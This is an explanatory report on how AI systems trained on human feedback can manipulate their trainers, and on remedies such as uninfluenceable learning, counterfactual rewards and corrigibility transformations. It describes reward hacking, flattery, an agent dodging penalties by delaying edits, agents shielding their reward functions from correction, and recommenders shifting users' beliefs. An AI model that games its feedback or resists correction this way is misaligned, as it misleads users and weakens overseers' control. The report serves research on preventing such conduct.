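# How a learning AI can manipulate the people who train it, and the case for cautious updates to what it values

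## How an AI learns what people want from their feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Developers use it when they cannot specify good behaviour in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Almost anyone can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one, but it is unclear how to express the difference as a formula based on the robot's sensor readings. In the paper's experiments with simulated robots and video games, people instead compared pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour, and a learning algorithm worked out a formula from their comparisons.

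Learning from human feedback became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that it is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside imitating worked examples and practising on tasks whose answers a program can check. A program that checks a sum gives the same result however politely the answer is phrased, but a person judging an answer can be informed or charmed by it. An AI that learns from people's feedback can therefore get better feedback either by serving them better or by manipulating them.

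In this report, a trainer is anyone whose feedback changes what an AI learns, including a contractor paid to rate answers and a teenager who taps a heart under a chatbot's reply.

### From one judgement to a changed policy

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or course of events a number for how good it is. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define it as a map from complete histories (everything the AI did and observed, from start to finish) to real numbers. Nobody can read such a function directly from a person's mind, so RLHF uses people's feedback to fit an approximation, called the reward model. The reward model is then used to train the policy, which is the rule or trained model by which the AI chooses what to do or say. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model.

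*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows a single judgement from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person giving feedback preferred the second answer. The training data includes the question, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not the reason for the choice. The person may have known who the president was, or the longer answer may just have seemed more careful. One comparison cannot separate these explanations, and if careful-sounding answers usually win, the reward model will score them highly whether or not they are correct.

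The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose Ramaphosa with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The person did choose it, so fitting widens the gap between the scores a little, in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Had the person chosen Zuma, fitting would have narrowed the gap in proportion to 0.73, nearly three times as much, because the model had given that choice a lower probability. Either change is a value update, which is a change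 after feedback in the AI's estimate of what its trainers want. Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same prediction as 2 and 1. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so a reward model can rank two answers without showing whether either is good.

The policy is trained next. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This step mostly doesn't involve people. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and built the reward model from their rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those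 of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the reward model only estimates what the contractors would prefer, and training a policy to score highly will lead it to answers that the reward model mistakenly overrates.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a policy π on the reward model's score minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)). The penalty grows as π makes an answer y to a prompt x more probable than the starting model ρ did, and β sets its weight. It is called a KL penalty because the average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It keeps the policy near the kinds of answers people judged, where the reward model's scores are still reliable.

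### A fixed batch or a running loop

In the simplest arrangement, people judge one batch of answers and give no further feedback during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this offline RLHF. People make their judgements before the policy is trained, so the policy can't alter them. It can only exploit the gap between the reward model and what people meant. That gap can be wide. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same moves.

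Their remedy was to keep collecting judgements as the behaviour changed. Ziegler and colleagues tested the same idea on language tasks. They retrained the reward model 19 times during training, each time with new judgements of the current policy's output. When the task was summarising online posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on a fixed batch of judgements. On simpler stylistic tasks, the fixed batch worked just as well.

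In online learning, an AI learns its reward function while already acting on it, so its actions can affect later feedback. Armstrong and colleagues point out that once the AI pursues a reward that people's future answers will help define, it can increase that reward by influencing those answers.

How serious this problem is depends on how training assigns credit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a training loop that the AI company Anthropic repeated roughly weekly. Crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies, and the researchers fitted new reward models to the old and new comparisons together, then trained new policies on those models. When the amount of data was held equal, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained partly on fresh judgements. Each policy was optimised against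 a reward model that had already been fitted, so it wasn't rewarded for influencing the people who would judge later rounds. But the loop as a whole could still reinforce tricks, because an answer that won its comparison by a trick entered the next round's data as a good answer.

Some feedback loops now run much faster. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, learns from whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. It describes this as unusual, since most developers use static datasets or paid labellers and release a new model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that users' responses to Composer, the company's coding agent, were used to produce a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the agent made to people's code. At one point the agent was putting off risky edits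 by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The developers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. The agent had affected which of its actions were judged, without changing anyone's opinion, and it could not have done this if the feedback had been a fixed batch.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Annotator feedback comes from people paid to rate outputs. They usually have instructions and often have no stake in the answer. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, mostly ranked replies to prompts that other people had written. Annotators also work quickly. The contractors who trained Christiano and colleagues' agents saw clips of one or two seconds and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. In this setting, a policy can affect only the impression one output makes in a short time, and it receives no information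 about the individual who will judge the output.

The AI can still pick up habits that annotators share, because the reward model learns them. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't tell them to penalise copying. Some labellers seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The trained policies became what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred their summaries even to reference summaries written by people. The labellers' judgement is open to question. When asked to pick the best of four summaries, they agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

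User feedback is the reaction of people using the product, such as a thumbs up. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue for training on it because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their priorities may not match the public's. Only about one message in a thousand received the heart reaction the team trained on, but each reaction came from the person the answer was for.

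The policy can draw on what the user may have revealed earlier in the conversation, such as a mood, a political opinion or a hope about what the answer will be. Han and colleagues' reward model took in up to ten turns of conversation along with the reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on users' long-term conversation histories. It has so far used fixed data, and it proposes a continuously updated model as the next step. A policy with access to such histories could affect what a user believes and how the user feels about the product, and it would have a record of how that user tends to respond.

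### Where influence becomes manipulation

Feedback manipulation occurs when an AI changes a trainer's feedback in some way other than by better meeting the trainer's own informed standards. Suppose a user has a false belief about a medicine and marks down every answer that contradicts it. A reply that lays out the evidence may change the user's later ratings, and so may a reply that sounds certain and cites a study that does not exist. The first reply is teaching, which the user would be glad of once they knew the facts, but the second is manipulation even if its conclusion is true.

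In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. They consider manipulation a harm in itself, whether or not the person ends up worse off.

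Outside the clear cases, manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to do it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, show why simple tests fail. Checking whether statements are true is not enough, since you can keep someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Secrecy looks more promising as a test, and they think some degree of it is probably necessary for manipulation. But a guilt trip can work on a person who sees exactly what is going on, an example that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. A test of harm requires estimating how the person would have changed without the AI and then judging which changes are bad. People will not agree on that judgment,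 at least in politics.

Simply forbidding AIs to influence people would not work either, because some are useful only if they do. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises in order to change what the student believes.

Defining manipulation by the trainer's own informed standards does not remove these difficulties. Someone still has to estimate what the trainer would say if they knew the facts and had time to think, and the trainer's standards may themselves shift over many conversations with the AI. But the definition rightly bases the judgment on the standards of the person whose feedback is changing.

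The definition also doesn't require intent, though many others do, including Akbulut and colleagues'. But training can produce manipulative behaviour that no one planned, not even the AI, and Han and colleagues' training shows how. The policy drafts four replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the policy more likely to write like the highest-scoring one. Suppose one draft in four flatters the reader, and flattery scores slightly better than plain speech. The flattering draft then scores highest slightly more than a quarter of the time, the next drafts are slightly more flattering, and the process repeats for around 10,000 steps. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for predicted heart reactions, their model began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". They classify this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward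 without doing what its designers wanted it to measure.

Carroll and colleagues make the fair objection that a definition of manipulation without intent would include flukes, such as a single manipulative remark from a system trying things at random. But a habit that training has reinforced is not a fluke, and it has the same effect on feedback whether or not anything inside the model resembles a plan. An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee that the model will learn the habit, because training may be too short or the model too weak to find it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention explains. Carroll and colleagues hold that designers remain responsible for what they build.

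### Four views on what to do

Armstrong and colleagues would make the learning process "uninfluenceable", meaning that the AI cannot steer it and feedback can only reveal facts the AI cannot change. Others reply that human values change anyway, partly through contact with AI, and that the task is to decide which changes are acceptable. A third group would limit what the AI optimises, for example to the immediate result of each action, so that it gains nothing from changing people's later judgements. The last proposal is to keep the AI uncertain about what people value and cautious in updating its values, so that it avoids options whose high scores may be errors.

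These views differ on questions of fact, including whether people have settled preferences for feedback to reveal or form many of them while answering, and how much an AI's behaviour changes the feedback people give. They also differ on whether manipulation takes a long campaign, or whether misleading and flattering answers already get immediate approval from a hurried annotator or a user who taps thumbs up. Caution helps only if a reward model is more uncertain about answers that score well for bad reasons.

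## The case for making the learning process impossible to steer

Armstrong and colleagues require that feedback only reveal facts the AI cannot change. This requirement takes care to state exactly, because manipulation can have the same form as learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces their paper, gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. You can visit the coin in an hour, and you want to know which side will be up in two hours. Before the visit you give heads a 50% chance, and afterwards you are certain of the answer. This description fits whether you looked at the coin and updated your prior belief or picked the coin up and set it to heads.

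A rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence separates the two cases. It says that the average of the beliefs you might hold after seeing some evidence must equal the belief you hold now. Someone who only looks at the coin is equally likely to end up 100% or 0% sure of heads, which averages to 50%, while someone who sets it to heads will end up 100% sure every time.

A method for learning people's preferences can seem careful and still break this rule. In another of the post's examples, an AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one who tells the truth and one who lies. It will accept the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects that guard to say "cake", and could supply death much more easily than cake. Its best plan is then to stop investigating, or to take control of the guard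 and make him say "death" before it becomes more certain that he is the truthful one.

### Two conditions on a learning process

Armstrong and colleagues model an AI that takes n actions and receives an observation after each one, so its complete history is h_n = a₁o₁a₂o₂…a_no_n. A learning process, written ρ, gives each possible reward function R a probability once the history is complete:

P(R | h_n, ρ)

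This definition is broad enough to cover both an AI that asks its trainer for instructions and one that writes down whatever reward function it likes and then adopts it.

The AI chooses its actions using its policy, π. The environment, μ, sets the probability of each observation the AI receives, given the history of actions and observations so far. A trainer's opinions and habits of answering are part of the environment. The AI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, that gives each possible environment a probability. But the history includes the AI's own actions, so a reward function that depends on the history may depend on what the AI chose to do.

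A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η that links reward functions to environments alone, such that for every reward function and every complete history

P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h_n, ξ)

On the right-hand side, the AI uses its history to work out which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines which reward function is correct, or at least how likely each one is to be correct. The AI's actions can affect how much it learns, but they cannot change which environment it is in or what that environment implies about the correct reward function.

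Unriggability is a weaker condition, which restricts only averages. Reward functions can be added and averaged like numbers, so e_ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) · R is the average reward function at the end of a history. A process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history h_m, the expression

Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h_n)

comes out the same whichever policy π the AI follows. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to reward functions. If some policy can shift the result, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

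### Banker or doctor?

The paper's running example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Throughout the example, the child's method of learning stays the same and only the child's prior beliefs about the parents change.

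Suppose the parents always agree and are equally likely to favour either career. Then the process is uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about which career the family favours, and asking either parent reveals it.

Now suppose that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 and the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of R_D. For the process to be uninfluenceable, a rule η would have to assign probability 1 to both reward functions in this environment. No rule can do that, so the right career is not settled until the child chooses whom to ask.

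Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because the child chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants a high reward will ask the mother.

The same learning process can be sound or corrupt depending on what the learner already knows, which makes it hard to certify a training method from its design alone. A chatbot with a long record of a user's conversations is more like the child who knows what each parent will say.

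New abilities can have the same effect as new knowledge. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, an earlier blog post that the paper cites, describes a bot that guards the private part of an online forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. The bot is safe if it can only send users one fixed message asking for the password. If it can send any message, as language models can, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in.

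### What an AI gains by steering

An AI can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues show this with an AI that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the AI plays white and gets a reward function that pays 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the AI plays black and gets a reward function that pays 1 if white doesn't win. Before the flip, the AI can swap the two reward functions but not the colours. Each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the AI earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

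The paper's first theorem is that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every complete history. An AI that maximises expected reward responds only to that average, so its best behaviour is the same under both processes. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of candidate environments, up to the full set of deterministic ones, each of which specifies what would happen after every possible sequence of actions. That set is large enough to produce the required averages in nearly all cases.

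The reward functions it needs can be strange, however. For the child whose parents are equally likely to give any combination of answers, the matching process assigns an even mixture of banker and doctor when the parents would disagree. When both would say "banker", it assigns 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, which actively penalises success as a doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know what the father would have said, and the average of the two possibilities is

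½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

just as in the original process.

This theorem offers only limited reassurance. It implies that the chess player who swaps its reward and throws the game is acting as some uninfluenceable learner would. In an uninfluenceable process, the AI learns about something outside its control, but that need not be what people want. An AI that found out what its trainers wanted and then did the opposite would still meet the definition.

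Riggable learning is worse, because it can lead an AI to act against every goal it might have. The child in the earlier example knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under either reward function, asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child still asks the mother. But asking the father would score higher under both functions, with 10 rather than 9 under the banker function and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it.

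Any riggable learning process can provably be relabelled so that the AI chooses an action that scores worse under every reward function. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages, so the structure of the learning stays the same. The proof starts from the last point in an episode where the AI's choice can still shift the expected reward function. Suppose action a leads on average to R₁ and action b to R₂. Relabel them so that R₁ gives 1 after a and 2 after b, while R₂ gives −1 after a and 0 after b. Both functions now give one point more after b, but the AI still chooses a, because it scores 1 under R₁ after a and only 0 under R₂ after b.

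The relabelled rewards may be ones that nobody would use, so the theorem doesn't predict how a particular system will behave. But it means that good behaviour from a riggable system is weak evidence of safety, because the present rewards may not cause the problem.

### Learning from what people would have said

The paper's remedy works on any learning process, and an example with an envelope shows how. Suppose you tell a new AI to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. If it follows the instruction properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because it can't change the past. If you tell it to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. The remedy is to tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if you had never turned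 it on. It can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would have contained if the AI had stayed off.

To apply this to a learning process ρ, designers choose a default policy π and define, for each environment μ,

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, μ) · P(R | h_n, ρ)

For a given environment, this method applies the original learning process to each history the default policy could have produced, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each history was. The average depends on the environment and the default policy, and the AI's actual actions affect neither. Those actions can only help the AI find out which environment it is in.

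Like the envelope from an hour ago, a fixed batch of annotator feedback is already settled, so the AI can't influence it. Counterfactual learning is meant for the harder case, in which people want to keep teaching an AI that is already acting.

Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic method that only makes a process unriggable. After each action, it adds a correction to the reward function that cancels any change the action would cause in the expected result. These corrections can distort what the AI learns. Suppose one action always leads to reward function R, while another lets an observation decide between R and R′, with equal chances. If the default is the action that always leads to R, the corrected process gives the AI an even mixture of R and R′ when the observation selects R′, and 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ when it selects R. The AI can no longer shift the expected reward function, but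 it also doesn't learn the one the observation selected.

The researchers tested the counterfactual method on a simulated robot in a grid of twelve squares. Money is one square north of the robot, a stethoscope is one square south, its father is one square west and its mother is two squares east. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every turn. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent which function is correct, and the first answer is final. If the robot never asks, its reward function remains an even mixture of the two. A standard agent used this process unchanged. A counterfactual agent had a default policy of walking to the mother, so its correct reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method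 that estimates how much reward each action eventually brings. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times.

When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The standard agent walked to the mother, heard "banker", then walked back to the money and scored 9.5. It could not act on an answer, however predictable, until that answer was in its history. The detour lowered the score by 0.4 under the doctor function too, so the agent was sacrificing reward with certainty.

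When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The standard agent avoided both parents and took the money. This scored 4.9 under the mixed reward function it had preserved (half of 10, minus a 0.1 penalty for one turn), but −0.1 under the doctor function that either parent would have given it. Cursor's coding agent did something similar when it put off risky edits.

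When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the standard agent asked the father, who was closer, and expected to score 5.2. The researchers had stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, and scored that way, the agent averaged 2.45. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and averaged 5.0. This result is weaker evidence than the other comparisons, because the standard agent would have scored higher if the researchers had stipulated that the father's answer was correct. The standard agent's errors in the other comparisons, asking a needless question and refusing to ask, are mistakes whichever parent is right.

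When the parents always agreed, the two agents behaved alike and scored 5.2.

The experiments are tiny, and the parents in them never change their minds. The robot gets its way by choosing whom to ask, or by not asking, which is closer to shopping around for advice than to deception. The results confirm that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the incentives in the theory, but they don't show how easily an AI could change a real trainer's answers.

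### Tracing an incentive to tamper with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same problem with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the AI's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a square show what the AI knows when it decides.

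In these diagrams, an AI can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Without such a chain, there is no incentive, however capable the AI becomes. A chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another. Researchers have since applied this rule to other designs, including *MONA* (2025), a method that removes the incentive to control later states by training on the immediate results of each action.

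Everitt and colleagues define feedback tampering as an AI improperly influencing how feedback trains or updates its reward function. In their example, a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the robot walks past. However, the robot can avoid the user, and it can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. A standard reinforcement learning agent sets the reward for rocks and diamonds to +1 each and then collects both. In the diagram of this example, the robot's action can affect its reward through its next reward function or through the positions of the rocks and diamonds. The user wants the robot to earn reward only through the positions.

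One way to break the unwanted chain is to have the robot judge its plans by its current reward function. This works only if the robot ignores the possibility that the function will change. A robot that considers that possibility will protect its current function from correction, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. If the robot instead plans as though the function were permanent, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

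Another way is direct learning, in which the reward depends on what the user really wants, and feedback serves only as evidence of that. In the causal diagram, no arrow leads from the robot's actions to the user's real wishes, so the process is uninfluenceable. The robot then goes to the user as soon as it can. Its only remaining incentive to influence feedback is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that even this can be dangerous, because an AI might forcibly interrogate someone to learn more about their preferences.

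Direct learning also needs a formula for how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants. The AI can't learn this formula from experience because it never observes what the user wants, so the designers have to supply it. They often assume that people pursue their goals roughly rationally, but feedback that the AI has tampered with may not fit that assumption. Bayesian updating could in principle account for steered feedback, but someone would have to specify how the steering works.

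Counterfactual learning avoids this difficulty. If the default policy is to go to the user and stay there, the robot can predict from experience that the user would have set the reward function to favour diamonds, so it pursues diamonds. The prediction is reliable only if the user's way of making corrections works the same in the real case and the imagined one.

The drawback is that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. This seems serious, since people often correct a system because of something it has just done. Cursor's developers, for instance, would have had no reason to change their agent's reward if it had not dodged risky edits. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the AI learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though its learning method will never change. It then has no reason to stop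 people from replacing that method if the method causes problems.

All these results depend on which arrows the designers leave out of their diagrams. For example, the analysis assumes that feedback affects only what the AI learns. If giving feedback also changed how the user behaved afterwards, the diagram would need another arrow, and the guarantee might no longer hold. The later blog post *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* shows how to translate between these diagrams and the formulas in the 2020 paper. In the translation, the environment μ corresponds to the outside world and the user's real wishes combined.

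### Fixing everything in advance

Armstrong and colleagues concede the main objection to their proposal. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI's behaviour can affect the modifications. To avoid this, designers have to settle a great deal before the AI starts, including what the terms in its instructions mean. If the AI learns by "asking a parent", someone must define "asking" and "parent". For the robot in the grid, asking means entering a particular square. For a chatbot, it is much less clear whether a leading question counts as asking, or whether a user is still an independent source after a year of daily conversations with it. The researchers regard this as a case of the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols refer to things in the world, and do not address it in the paper.

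This objection is hard to answer, since the point of human feedback is that developers don't have to specify everything in advance. Making the process uninfluenceable would give up much of that flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues hope for a compromise, an "almost unriggable" process that is easier to specify and change, but they leave finding one to future research.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* doubts that the condition would prevent manipulation even if designers could meet it. Suppose an AI has a permanently fixed reward function that counts how often its human teacher smiles. Its learning process is trivially uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn, but the AI still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The example is extreme, but it shows that the condition prevents an AI from manipulating people to change its goals, but not from manipulating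 them to achieve the goals it already has. The commenter suggests that a fuller definition would have to represent the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do something close to this. They label as "delicate" the parts of the world that an AI shouldn't use as a means to its ends, such as a person's political beliefs. They then train the AI on the reward each action would have earned if the delicate parts had developed as they would under some default behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and a standard agent pushes the person into a river. Their method scores every plan as if the person had stayed put, so the short path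 appears worthless and the modified agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will take the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are versions of this idea, including counterfactual reward functions, Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable learning, and decoupled approval, in which people rate a different action from the one the AI took. Each proposal removes the AI's incentive to influence the delicate part, but the AI may still influence it as a side effect. The proposals are therefore safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate part stable when this condition holds, and they say the earlier work assumed stability without acknowledging it.

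Their second experiment shows that when the assumption fails, an AI can change people even if it has no incentive to. They simulated a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, each of whom becomes more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed the drift in those tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the drift continued, and some occurred even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that was enough to change them. The researchers built this effect into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how malleable real people are.

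A more recent proposal keeps the counterfactual idea but lets people make real corrections. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the problem that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from changing it. In Hudson's design, the AI may refuse any update at no cost, and each action earns what it would have been worth if the AI had refused, whether or not it did. Accepting updates earns a small bonus, δ. The reward for taking action a in state s is

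Q(s, a while refusing updates) + δ if the AI accepts updates

where Q is the total future reward that the AI could expect under its original goal. Because refusal is free, the AI has no reason to spend effort on preventing an update, by hiding mistakes for instance. Because acceptance pays slightly more, it accepts. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no value in itself on which goal the AI has, and that under certain conditions it costs nothing in performance.

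Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual learner, an AI trained this way would respond to corrections that people make because of its own behaviour. But Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage the AI from preventing updates when it can do so without giving anything up. A chatbot may give up almost nothing by adding a reassuring sentence that prevents a complaint.

Recent mathematical work on helpful AI still assumes that the AI cannot influence what people want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a model in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows the preferences that determine it. The paper's guarantees allow those preferences to change between rounds, provided the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. When the preferences can adapt during play, the paper proves fundamental limits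 on how well an assistant can learn to help.

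## The case that human values move and no fixed target exists

An uninfluenceable learning process needs a target that the AI cannot change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that people's values are fixed enough to be that target. Their first example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. It is unclear which Alice the assistant should obey. The assistant may also have helped cause the second request. If it was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

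If the AI helps to change a person's values, designers must decide which of the person's values count, and when, before they can tell it to protect the "true" ones from influence.

### Rewards that change with the person

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a single reward function R. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, is

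⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, and R_θ scores events as the person would in state θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the situation from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. An action can therefore change both what happens and how the person scores it.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs and moods. The researchers define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person at that moment. Current methods do not reliably separate values from moods or mistakes, so the inferred reward function can change when someone turns down food after a large meal, even though their values have not changed. The researchers agree that such cases ideally shouldn't count.

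A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy earns more expected reward when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Which policies the person would consider best then depends on which θ they have.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, while influenced Bob scores them at −100 and 100. Each Bob also applies his scores to times when he would feel differently, so natural Bob wouldn't want the content even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The best policy is therefore never to show the content by natural Bob's scores, and always to show it by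 influenced Bob's.

### Which Bob should do the scoring?

One natural answer is to score each step by the values Bob holds at that step. This gives the real-time objective, Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories for n steps, the first step scores −100 and each later one scores 100, for a total of 100n − 200. Doing nothing scores 10n. Doing nothing therefore scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but influencing Bob scores higher over three (100 against 30). An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

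A defender of the objective could reply that, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses. That assumes a point of reward means the same to both Bobs and that their points can be added together. Natural Bob arguably should have given conspiracy content a much lower score, since he stood to lose his whole outlook. But if he may lower his score to get his way, influenced Bob may raise his in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

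Carroll and colleagues give a second example, in which the AI's influence is harder to defend. A person's initial self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the influenced self gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both selves prefer inaction. Yet under the real-time objective, the best plan over three steps is to influence the person twice and then stop, which scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving the person alone. The AI gains by creating a self that gives higher scores to everything. Armstrong and colleagues found the same fault in riggable learning, where an AI chooses a policy that scores worse under every reward function.

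Letting the final Bob score the whole episode is no better, although people often judge an experience best in hindsight. If the AI converts Bob, this objective gives natural Bob no say. It favours influence even in a one-step episode, because converted Bob gives that step 100 and unconverted Bob would have given it 10.

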